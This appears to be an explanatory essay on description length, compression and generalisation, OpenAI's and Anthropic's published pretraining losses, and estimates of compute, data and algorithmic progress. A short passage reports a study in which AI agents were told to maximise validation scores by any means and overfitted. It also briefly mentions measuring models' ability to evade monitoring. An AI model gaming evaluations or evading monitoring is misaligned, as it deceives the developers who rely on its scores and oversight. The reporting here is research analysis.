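For the 2,000-bit addition rule and δ = 0.01, the numerator is 1,386 + 5 = 1,391. The true error can exceed the training error by at most 26 percentage points with 10,000 examples, 8 with 100,000, and 2.6 with a million. The bound is tighter for a rule that makes no mistakes on the training data. A rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of all cases gets n random examples all right with probability at most e^(−εn). The same counting argument then limits the true error to 1,391/n, which is 14% for 10,000 examples and 1.4% for 100,000.

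At 180 examples, where the rule becomes shorter than the list, neither version guarantees anything. So a rule can be the best available description long before its success on new cases is guaranteed. A memorised list never gets such a guarantee, because its length grows with the data. With K = 11n, the square root stays at about 1.95 however many examples there are, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

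The bound assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. It covers the held-out sums of numbers below 1,000 but not sums of six-digit numbers, even though the addition rule works for both. A rule with a long description may also generalise well, although the bound doesn't guarantee it.

### Whether a model with billions of parameters can be compact

The number of parameters in a model sets only an upper limit on its description length. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters takes 16 billion bits to write out, and with K that large the Occam bound is useless for most datasets. But the model may have a much shorter description, just as a file of a million zeros can be described in a few words. The bound does not penalise a rule for coming from a huge set of possibilities if the rule itself has a short code, so *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or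 Different* recommends combining a very flexible model with a preference for simple solutions.

Applying this reply to real networks requires a code that does not write out every parameter. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) uses one called prequential coding. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first few labels using the network's poor predictions, both sides train on those labels, and the sender encodes the next few with the improved network. The receiver reconstructs the parameters by repeating the training, so the sender never has to transmit them. The code length is the sum of the losses on each batch just before the network trains on it, which is the area under the loss curve. If a network's loss on our sums fell steadily from 11 bits to zero over the first 1,000 examples, the code would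 take 5,500 bits whether the network had a thousand parameters or a billion.

Blier and Ollivier compared ways of encoding the labels of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Listing the labels took 199,000 bits, and a two-part code that included every network parameter in full took more than 8.6 million. The prequential code took 4,100 bits, and the network it used classified 99.5% of new images correctly. Random labels could not be compressed, even though a network can memorise them.

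Prequential coding has a serious drawback for language models. Most of the loss on text comes from unpredictability that no model could remove, and the code adds bits for it with every token. To correct for this, researchers often subtract the bits that the finished model would need to encode the same text and treat the rest as the size of the model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses this estimate but acknowledges that it is not rigorous.

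Qiu and colleagues avoid the problem with requential coding, which they introduced in July 2026. A student network proposes passages drawn from its own predictions, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce. A teacher network, which trains on real text, picks one of the proposals in such a way that its picks follow the teacher's own probabilities. The student trains on the chosen passage. The sender transmits only its position in the list, and the receiver, who has a copy of the student, regenerates the passage and trains on it too. If Q is the teacher's distribution and P the student's, each pick costs about

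KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ [Q(x)/P(x)]

bits. Suppose the teacher is certain of the next digit in a sum while the student considers all ten equally likely. The difference costs log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and the cost disappears once the student has learned to add. If the next word is one of a thousand equally likely surnames and both networks know this, the cost is zero, whereas a prequential code would pay 10 bits every time.

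In tests on text and images with models of 100 million parameters, each trained on 2 billion tokens, the new code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential one. Language models trained with 20 tokens per parameter could be encoded in about one bit per parameter. That figure fell as the models grew, so the generalisation guarantee became tighter, even for models with a billion parameters. Combining the predictions of up to eight networks also shortened the code needed to reach a given loss, although it multiplied the number of parameters.

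Although the code describes the student rather than the teacher, and still includes anything the student learned and later forgot, it answers the objection about parameters. At one bit per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, the model has 0.05 bits for each token of training text. A token carries about 2.8 bits at Chinchilla's predicted loss, so such a model could store less than 2% of its training text word for word, even if it stored nothing else. This is strong evidence against large-scale memorisation. But at one bit per parameter, a billion-parameter model could still hold 500,000 rules as long as our addition rule, so a very large bag of heuristics would fit.

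A more direct test is whether networks with shorter codes generalise better. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) studies prequential regret, which is the prequential code length minus the number of bits the finished network needs for the same labels. The paper proves that, on average, regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained parameters if the network fits its labels well without purely memorising them. Across 540 image classifiers, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap (loss on new images minus loss on training images), compared with 0.25 for the rival measure of the information stored in the parameters. A second set of 99 networks gave similar results, apart from three that had barely learned their task.

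This correlation follows partly from how regret is calculated. Each term of the prequential sum is the network's loss on labels it has not yet trained on. Subtracting the finished network's loss on those labels gives something very like a generalisation gap, averaged over training. Regret is still useful because it requires no test set, but the correlation is not independent evidence that short codes cause generalisation. The team did not test language models.

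### Why AI research agents overfit so little

Description length also helps to explain why repeatedly using the same validation data to choose between models has done surprisingly little harm in practice, even though it ought to fit developers' choices to chance features of the data. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used AI agents to investigate why. Agents are easier to study than people because a fresh agent remembers nothing of earlier work.

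One agent improved a model over up to several hundred attempts, seeing its validation score each time. A second agent summarised the winning strategy in 32 tokens, and a third tried to reproduce the result from only the summary and the training data. The third agent came within 5% of the original result for 38 of 41 improved models across eight datasets. In a separate experiment, the first agent was told only whether each attempt beat the previous best, and it did at least as well on all eight datasets as it had with the full scores. With 50 attempts and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of feedback, so the validation data can have contributed at most about 24 bits to the final choice. By the counting argument, this limits the gap between measured and true performance to 4.7 percentage points for 5,000 validation examples.

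Bertran and colleagues then encouraged agents to cheat by giving them the validation data and telling them to maximise the score by any means. Of 102 models, 38 clearly overfitted. None of these 38 results could be reproduced from a 128-token summary, because a summary that short can describe a good strategy but not the quirks of a particular dataset. Only 6 of the other 64 models failed the same test.

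A short training recipe could still produce a network full of heuristics. The summaries are also short only because the reader already knows the field. For example, a few characters can specify an optimiser to a reader who knows how to program it.

### Sutskever's argument for unsupervised learning

The Occam bound applies most directly to supervised learning, in which a network trains on the task it will later perform. Pretraining is unsupervised, yet it makes a network useful for tasks other than predicting text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, offered an explanation in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* transcribes the talk.

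Let X be a large body of unlabelled data and Y the data of the task that matters, and let C be the length of a file after compression. A good compressor that receives both together should do at least as well as one that receives them separately, because it can use patterns in X to compress Y. The saving measures the structure they share:

C(X) + C(Y) − C(X, Y)

If X and Y each contain a thousand of our sums, compressing them separately means storing the addition rule twice, which takes 4,000 bits. Compressing them together takes 2,000, because once the compressor has compressed X, it needs almost no extra bits for the answers in Y. Sutskever says that such a learner has low regret, meaning that hardly any other method could have got more help from X. If X is random noise, it doesn't help, but the learner loses nothing by trying to use it.

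The ideal compressor for this purpose is the shortest program, which nobody can compute. Sutskever proposes that training a large neural network approximates the search for it. A network is a small computer, training searches through the programs it can run, and a bigger network can run more of them. This would explain why scale produces compression. As evidence, he cites a 2020 OpenAI experiment in which networks learned to predict images one pixel at a time. The better a network predicted pixels, the better a simple classifier could identify objects from the network's internal values. The best result on a standard set of small images was 99% accuracy.

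Delétang and colleagues found a more surprising case of shared structure. Chinchilla, which trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 48.0% of their size and recorded speech to 21.0%, not counting its parameters. The figures were 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images, and 30.3% for FLAC, a format designed for sound. Small networks trained only on Wikipedia made the photographs about twice as large. Chinchilla must therefore have learned something from its much broader training that carries over to images. That could be just the ability to recognise gradual change and repetition in a string of numbers, which would already save many bits without any concept of what the photographs show.

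The argument is weakest where it moves from the ideal compressor to the trained network. The shortest program captures shared structure by definition, but the usual training loss measures only the bits needed for the data, not the length of the rule. Any pressure towards short rules has to come from elsewhere, such as weight decay. Sutskever presented his theory as partial, pointing out that the guarantee for supervised learning requires the training and test data to come from the same distribution, and that one can explain much of what GPT models do without mentioning compression. In a later interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

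### From few bits to meaningful concepts

A short description is not necessarily a concept. Sixty ten-digit phone numbers take about 2,000 bits, the same as the addition rule, but the rule accounts for far more data, while the phone numbers account only for themselves. Even a high ratio of data to bits doesn't show that a network represents anything a person would recognise as an idea. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), which measures in bits what a model learns during training, specifies that these bits describe predictive compression and not "semantic or representation-level information".

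Description length also depends on the language. Python has addition built in, so the addition rule is just "a+b", which takes 24 bits and makes up for its length by the third example rather than after 180. Translating from one language to another adds at most the length of a translation program, so the choice of language hardly matters for very large datasets, but for small ones it can determine which rule is shortest. A neural network's design and training procedure give it its own "language", in which some functions are easy to express and others are not.

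The proof of the Occam bound works in any of these languages. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* argues that the bound depends on having few candidates, or giving most of the weight to a few, before looking at the data, and not on the candidates being short. Someone could choose 2²⁰⁰⁰ extremely long programs before seeing the data, number them, and get the same guarantee for each as for a 2,000-bit rule. A preference for theories with the fewest occurrences of the letter "e" would satisfy the mathematics equally well, and would be a poor preference only because few theories that fit the world would rank highly.

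Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that trading some fit to the data for simplicity can be justified, but that any such justification is relative to the models under consideration. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) applies a similar point to neural networks. Every predictor, including one that generalises badly, corresponds to some measure of description length and so favours simplicity in some sense. The explanation that networks generalise because they favour simple functions is therefore incomplete until it identifies which functions are simple for a particular network and shows that the regularities in its data are among them.

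## Whether better prediction means more capability

A model that predicts text better also compresses it better, whether it holds many patterns or a few rules. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks tracking this improvement is key to understanding how AI advances. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he describes pretraining as training a compressor and says developers' other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining creates. In November 2026, he proposed that developers use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits on their models. No developer would cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring what its models do. As a first step, he published loss figures for OpenAI's models, though companies rarely share such figures.

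### OpenAI's loss curve

The published figures are log-perplexities, another name for prediction losses. They use natural logarithms, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). A loss of 0.99 therefore means the model typically gave the true token a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%.

The test data are a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which is not public, so it cannot be in training text taken from the web. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a conversation among OpenAI staff, records one of them joking that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code).

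overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. A Chinese news report, 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, gives the abilities that Pachocki ties to each level.

| Loss | Typical probability of the true token | Abilities Pachocki ties to this level |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
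| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning, the basis of the later "o" models |
| below 0.80 | above 45% | Major abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Solving one long-standing open problem in mathematics after another |
| 0.68–0.70 (a forecast) | about 50% | New abilities for which no tests exist yet |

Between the first level and the fourth, the encoded code becomes only 23% shorter, yet the models went from holding a conversation to answering questions that researchers had worked on for years. But Pachocki matched abilities to losses in hindsight. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

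Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody knows the floor for such data. If the floor for this code were 0.60, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.30, the same fall would have removed about a quarter. He suggests that a tiny further reduction close to the floor could bring a large gain in intelligence.

### Earlier evidence of a straight line

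Researchers had tested the link between loss and ability before. In 2022 a team followed models of different sizes from one family through training and found that models with equal loss did about equally well on tests, whatever their size. A 2024 study compared models from different developers, with different designs and training data. It found an almost linear relationship between the number of bits a model needed per character of text and its average test score. The correlation was about −0.95 in each area the study covered, so the number of bits accounted for about 90% of the variation in scores.

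In 2025 another team disputed the straight line for code. Using a wider range of programming languages and tasks, it found a logarithmic curve and suggested that the earlier line was one end of it. On this curve, scores rise by the same number of points each time the loss halves, rather than each time it falls by 0.1 bits, so going from 0.4 to 0.2 bits adds as many points as going from 0.8 to 0.4. If the curve is right, equal reductions in loss would add more ability as loss falls, much as Pachocki suspects.

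The 2024 comparison covered pretrained models before post-training, so it could not show whether the linear relationship would continue once developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

### The change of pace in 2026

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, analysed OpenAI's figures two days after their release. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports losses for 13 models and fits two straight lines to them, excluding an unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at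 the later rate and more than three years at the earlier one.

Loss did not fall steadily over the period covered by the first line. GPT-4 followed GPT-3.5 within about a year, and its loss was 0.08 lower, a drop that would take three and a half years at the line's slope. As thezvi points out, GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and had nearly the same loss, and steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. The break therefore marks the end of a plateau as well as the start of a rapid fall.

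One explanation is that OpenAI has found much better ways to pretrain models, perhaps with help from the models themselves. 杨 reports that Pachocki says AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms. Pachocki also thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances is conceivable as early as 2027.

gw (2026), a user of the online forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the results of that time all at once. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI also had far more computing power than it had been using for pretraining, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. gw does not claim to know this is right, but calls it the null hypothesis and thinks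 METR should have included it.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, supports gw. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) argued that OpenAI had put off larger pretraining runs because post-training gave better returns. Developers had typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Once they had the techniques behind reasoning models, tripling the small post-training budget improved models at least as much as tripling the large pretraining budget. Epoch AI expected the returns to even out and OpenAI's next flagship model to use much more compute.

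The loss curve of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, helps to separate the two explanations. If OpenAI's delay caused the break in its curve, a company that had kept improving its pretraining should show a weaker break. METR found roughly this when Anthropic published its curve in December. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. The delay therefore probably accounts for much of OpenAI's break, but it cannot explain why Anthropic's loss would also fall faster in the same year.

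The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Toby Ord, who made the argument above about steeply diminishing returns, suspects this, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. GPT-4o also split text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and thezvi notes that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. Suppose a file makes 250 tokens under the old scheme and 240 under the new one. A model with a total loss of 227.5 on the file averages 0.91 per token under the old scheme and about 0.95 under the new, although it predicts the file equally well. The new tokens might therefore make progress after GPT-4 look slower than it was, but they could not produce the fall in 2026 unless the scheme changed again.

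Ord has also objected that newer models train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found little sign of this in models whose weights anyone can download. These models' losses on code, web text and other material were strongly correlated. But OpenAI's training data may have changed differently.

### Capability scores without a matching break

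Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, shows no change in trend in early 2026, and neither does METR's index. If loss measured intelligence directly, test scores should have started to rise faster then too.

Such indices have to compare models that took different tests. For an index limited to mathematics, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the formula

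P(model i answers question j correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the difficulty of the question, and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and a model whose ability is two units higher succeeds 88% of the time. Epoch AI fits all these numbers together, then rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

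In April 2026 Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had begun improving faster when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at that time. Capability scores and loss therefore changed pace at different times, with capability scores changing first.

The timing also differs between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist observes that only OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, while Anthropic's sped up in late 2025, each by a factor of about two. He suggests that both speedups may reflect large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

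On 5 December three METR researchers proposed a reason for the mismatch Techkoll describes. They think models differ both in how well the pretrained network predicts and in how well the finished model uses a long output to work towards an answer. Benchmarks usually let a model write as much as it likes, so scores depend on both. If OpenAI's models improved mostly at using long outputs during 2024 and 2025, and mostly at prediction during 2026, their scores could have risen steadily throughout. METR published this as a research note, which gets less review than its reports. The hypothesis needs a direct test, such as comparing old and new models when they are allowed only a short answer.

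### Different abilities at the same loss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 scaling laws paper, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" because developers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He also published Anthropic's loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model had a much lower loss and also scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, so in this case prediction and ability improved together.

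Kaplan sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. The clearest example, which Lorica (2026) picks out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, is that GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's in-house capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these scores and those of other OpenAI models.

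| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If this scale is comparable with Epoch AI's, where the best models gain 16.6 points a year, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about sixteen months of progress. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller gap. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

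In the table, better prediction still went with greater ability among models with similar post-training. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher. But a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable.

Loss doesn't reflect these gains because developers measure it on the pretrained network, before reinforcement learning, and because the test doesn't let the network write out intermediate steps. A network that has to give the first digit of a long sum immediately must do all the carrying internally. If it can write out the columns one at a time, it needs only single-digit sums and a carry at each step. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to work this way and to check its results, even if the pretrained network predicts text no better than before.

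The second drawback is that a developer could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model, for instance by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test data makes the model's loss infinite, however capable it is otherwise.

The third drawback is that developers facing a limit on loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models unintended behaviour. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds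 up AI research.

### How fast ability grows when loss stays fixed

Ivanov estimated how much progress takes place without any fall in loss. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, which had from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model on text written after all the models' training data, and corrected for differences in tokens. He then fitted

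capability score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. The value of c is 6.9 points a year, so if two models had the same loss, the one released a year later would score 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as theirs did, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%.

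If this held for closed models such as OpenAI's, a limit on loss could slow progress by roughly half at most. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially because developers would put more effort into other methods once a limit was in place. The estimate also doesn't show that lower loss caused half of the progress. The release date stands in for everything else that changed over time, including better reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and developers who pretrain better models may also be better at these other methods.

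### What a fall in loss says about patterns and rules

The fall in loss on OpenAI's private code rules out the crudest form of the accumulation account, because the models had not seen that code and so could not have improved by storing it. They may still have improved by learning more about how programmers usually name variables, lay out files and call common libraries, since private code resembles public code in these respects.

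The average loss also doesn't show which tokens the model predicts better. It could fall by 0.15 per token, from 0.91 to 0.76, because the model predicts every token slightly better, as it might after learning many small things about style. It could fall by the same amount if 6.5% of tokens went from a guess among ten equally likely options to certainty, which lowers the loss on each of them by ln 10, or about 2.3. A newly learned rule might have this second effect, but so might a list of the functions in a popular library. Even a full breakdown of the loss by token would therefore be ambiguous unless it separated cases that a rule covers from cases that a list covers.

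Progress at a fixed loss is equally hard to interpret. Scores on tests of every kind could rise because models learned a general habit of checking each step, which would be a compact rule with many uses, or because they practised on thousands of separate kinds of problem. One of Epoch AI's results slightly favours the second explanation. The fourth measure in its April analysis, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration with reasoning models. Models taking that test have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. A general improvement in reasoning should still have raised scores there. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

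High scores combined with low loss do not settle the question either. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) argues that this combination shows that the benchmark is statistically close to the training data, and is therefore only a weak test of generalisation. A model's expected loss on a benchmark is the benchmark's unpredictability plus the divergence KL(Q‖P) between the benchmark's distribution Q and the model's distribution P. If training has made P match the training data, a small divergence means that the benchmark resembles those data. This inference fails if the model has learned a rule that applies beyond the training data. For example, a network that has learned to carry when adding would have low loss even on sums much longer than any it trained on.

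## How much came from compute, data and better methods

Between 2019 and 2026, developers used far more compute and also changed their models' training text and training methods. A benchmark score shows only the combined result. To separate the contributions, researchers estimate how much compute an older method would have needed to match a newer one.

### Measuring a gain

Suppose a team has an old recipe and a new one, each consisting of a network design and a training procedure. It uses each recipe to train a model at each of three amounts of compute, all on the same data, then gives all six models the same test.

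| Operations | Old recipe's score | New recipe's score | Compute-efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 30 | 33 | 2 |
| 10¹⁸ | 40 | 46 | 4 |
| 10¹⁹ | 50 | 59 | 8 |

The old recipe gains 10 points from every tenfold increase in compute. With 10¹⁷ operations, the new recipe scores 33, and the old one would need about 2 times as much compute (10^0.3) to match it, so the compute-efficiency gain is about 2. With 10¹⁹ operations, the new recipe scores 59, and the old one would need about 8 times as much (10^0.9).

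The gain grows because the new recipe improves by 13 points for each tenfold increase in compute, while the old one improves by only 10. If both improved at the same rate, the gain would be the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) calls a method scale-dependent if its gain changes with compute.

When a method's benefit depends on scale, no single way of dividing the credit between compute and the method is correct. Moving from the old recipe at 10¹⁷ operations to the new one at 10¹⁹ adds 29 points. If the team increases compute first, compute adds 20 points and the recipe adds 9. If it changes the recipe first, the recipe adds 3 points and compute adds 26. A common compromise, the Shapley value, averages the two orders, which gives compute 23 points and the recipe 6.

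Scale dependence can also create apparent progress without any new invention. A developer who uses the new recipe with 10¹⁷ operations this year and 10¹⁹ in two years' time will see its gain over the old recipe rise from twofold to eightfold. Gundlach and colleagues give a more realistic case, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to a network design from before 2017, but stays at twice that of an ordinary network of the current design.

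The distortion is smaller over short periods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model performs as well as the 2025 methods would with 10²⁶, a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. If the company retrained the model with only the 10²⁵ operations it had used in 2025, the result might match the 2025 methods at 2.5 × 10²⁵, a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson guesses that companies compare consecutive models in this way, so scale dependence would inflate their figures only a little.

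### Better data or better recipes

Forecasters often credit everything that compute doesn't explain to "algorithmic progress". Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of this progress comes from better data. He admitted that he had no detailed evidence and proposed testing the claim by using a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe to train separate models on each year's data, always with the same compute.

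Thirteen months later, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, reported a larger version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose a published recipe and a public dataset, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ operations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, an open model, and differed in their optimisers, initial parameter values and several parts of the network. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, contained text from scrapes of the whole internet, which a trained classifier had selected as likely to improve a model.

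Patel and Han compared the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They couldn't compare them by loss because the choice of test text would have favoured one dataset or another. A model trained mostly on forum posts, for example, predicts forum posts well. Benchmark scores are noisier than losses, so they repeated runs with different random starting points.

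At 10¹⁹ operations, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0, and the improvement in recipes was equivalent to multiplying it by 3.7. If the two gains multiply, their combined effect is equivalent to about 44 times as much compute. Data then account for about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which converts multiplied factors into sums.

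Improvements in data and recipes also worked almost independently. Patel and Han fitted a simple model in which each dataset and each recipe adds a fixed number of points to the score, whatever it is combined with. This model explained 88% of the variance in scores. A developer could therefore update only the data or only the recipe from 2019 to 2025 and still get most of the benefit of that change.

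Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. Much of it aimed to make larger amounts of compute usable, and comparisons at small scale cannot show that benefit. As networks grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become too slow to finish. A change that prevents such a failure may save no compute in a small network that would have trained successfully anyway.

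They also expect careful selection of data to matter less for large models. A small network can store little, so poor text displaces something useful, while a large one can take in much more and still learn from the good parts. Strict selection also leaves less text, so a developer with a lot of compute would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works less well than using a larger dataset of lower average quality.

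An opposite effect could make better datasets more valuable at scale. With 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ operations trains a network of about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText has enough text for that. Chinchilla used nearly 60,000 times as much compute and 1.4 trillion tokens, so a developer using only OpenWebText would have had to repeat it more than 150 times. The experiment therefore mostly measured the quality of the text and left out the benefit of having more of it. These runs cannot show whether the factor of 12.0 would rise or fall at the scale of a current model. Patel and Han also did not test synthetic data, meaning text generated by AI models, which developers now use widely.

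### Estimates from the historical record

The standard estimate comes from published results rather than new training runs. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on one of three standard collections of text. They fitted a version of Hoffmann's scaling law in which each parameter and token counts for more as the years pass:

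N_eff = N e^(g(Y − Y₀)), D_eff = D e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of the model, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are the rates at which methods improve the use of parameters and data. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data (N times D), so better methods increase effective compute at the rate g + h. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months, which is a roughly threefold gain in efficiency per year.

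Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold, though Ho and colleagues never observed a gain that large between any two models. Compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Using Shapley values, they attribute between 60% and 95% of the improvement in performance to compute and the rest to better methods. They cannot distinguish better data from better use of the same data, so their "algorithmic progress" includes both.

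Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in experiments. They removed well-known innovations from a small modern network, one at a time and together, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All of them together, including the change of network design, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested still gave a total factor of less than 100.

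The remaining gain seems to come from improvements whose benefit grows with scale, especially the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Many language models before 2017 were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and keep a running memory. Transformers, the design behind current language models, let each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. In the experiments, transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at a high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one.

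The team extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the trend level for notable models in 2023, and got a 3,360-fold total gain. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, the corrected balance of parameters and data found by Hoffmann's team 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The first two both depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the gain in logarithmic terms. These figures rest on a very long extrapolation, because the largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters. The team also ran no experiments on datasets.

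Scale dependence may explain part of the difference between Patel and Han's result and the historical trend. A gain of 3 times a year would compound to about 730 times over six years, not 44. However, all of Patel and Han's recipes used transformers, so their comparison excludes the design change that mattered most in the earlier period.

In February 2026 Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 paper, revised his view in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was that efficiency grows about 10 times a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. He doubted that new algorithms could explain this. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two designs are broadly similar. He thinks most of the gain comes from better data, and that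 scaling up a few methods whose benefits depend on scale also contributes a lot.

Part of the apparent gain from data comes from how researchers count compute. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a 2019 model that kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Estimates usually include only the small model's compute and leave out the compute used to train the larger model it depended on.

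Two estimates with different scopes widen the range. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates the gain at about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of ability.

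| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Methods, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and datasets at 10¹⁹ operations, 2019–2025 | 1.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Methods, extrapolated to large scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Methods and data in pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 |
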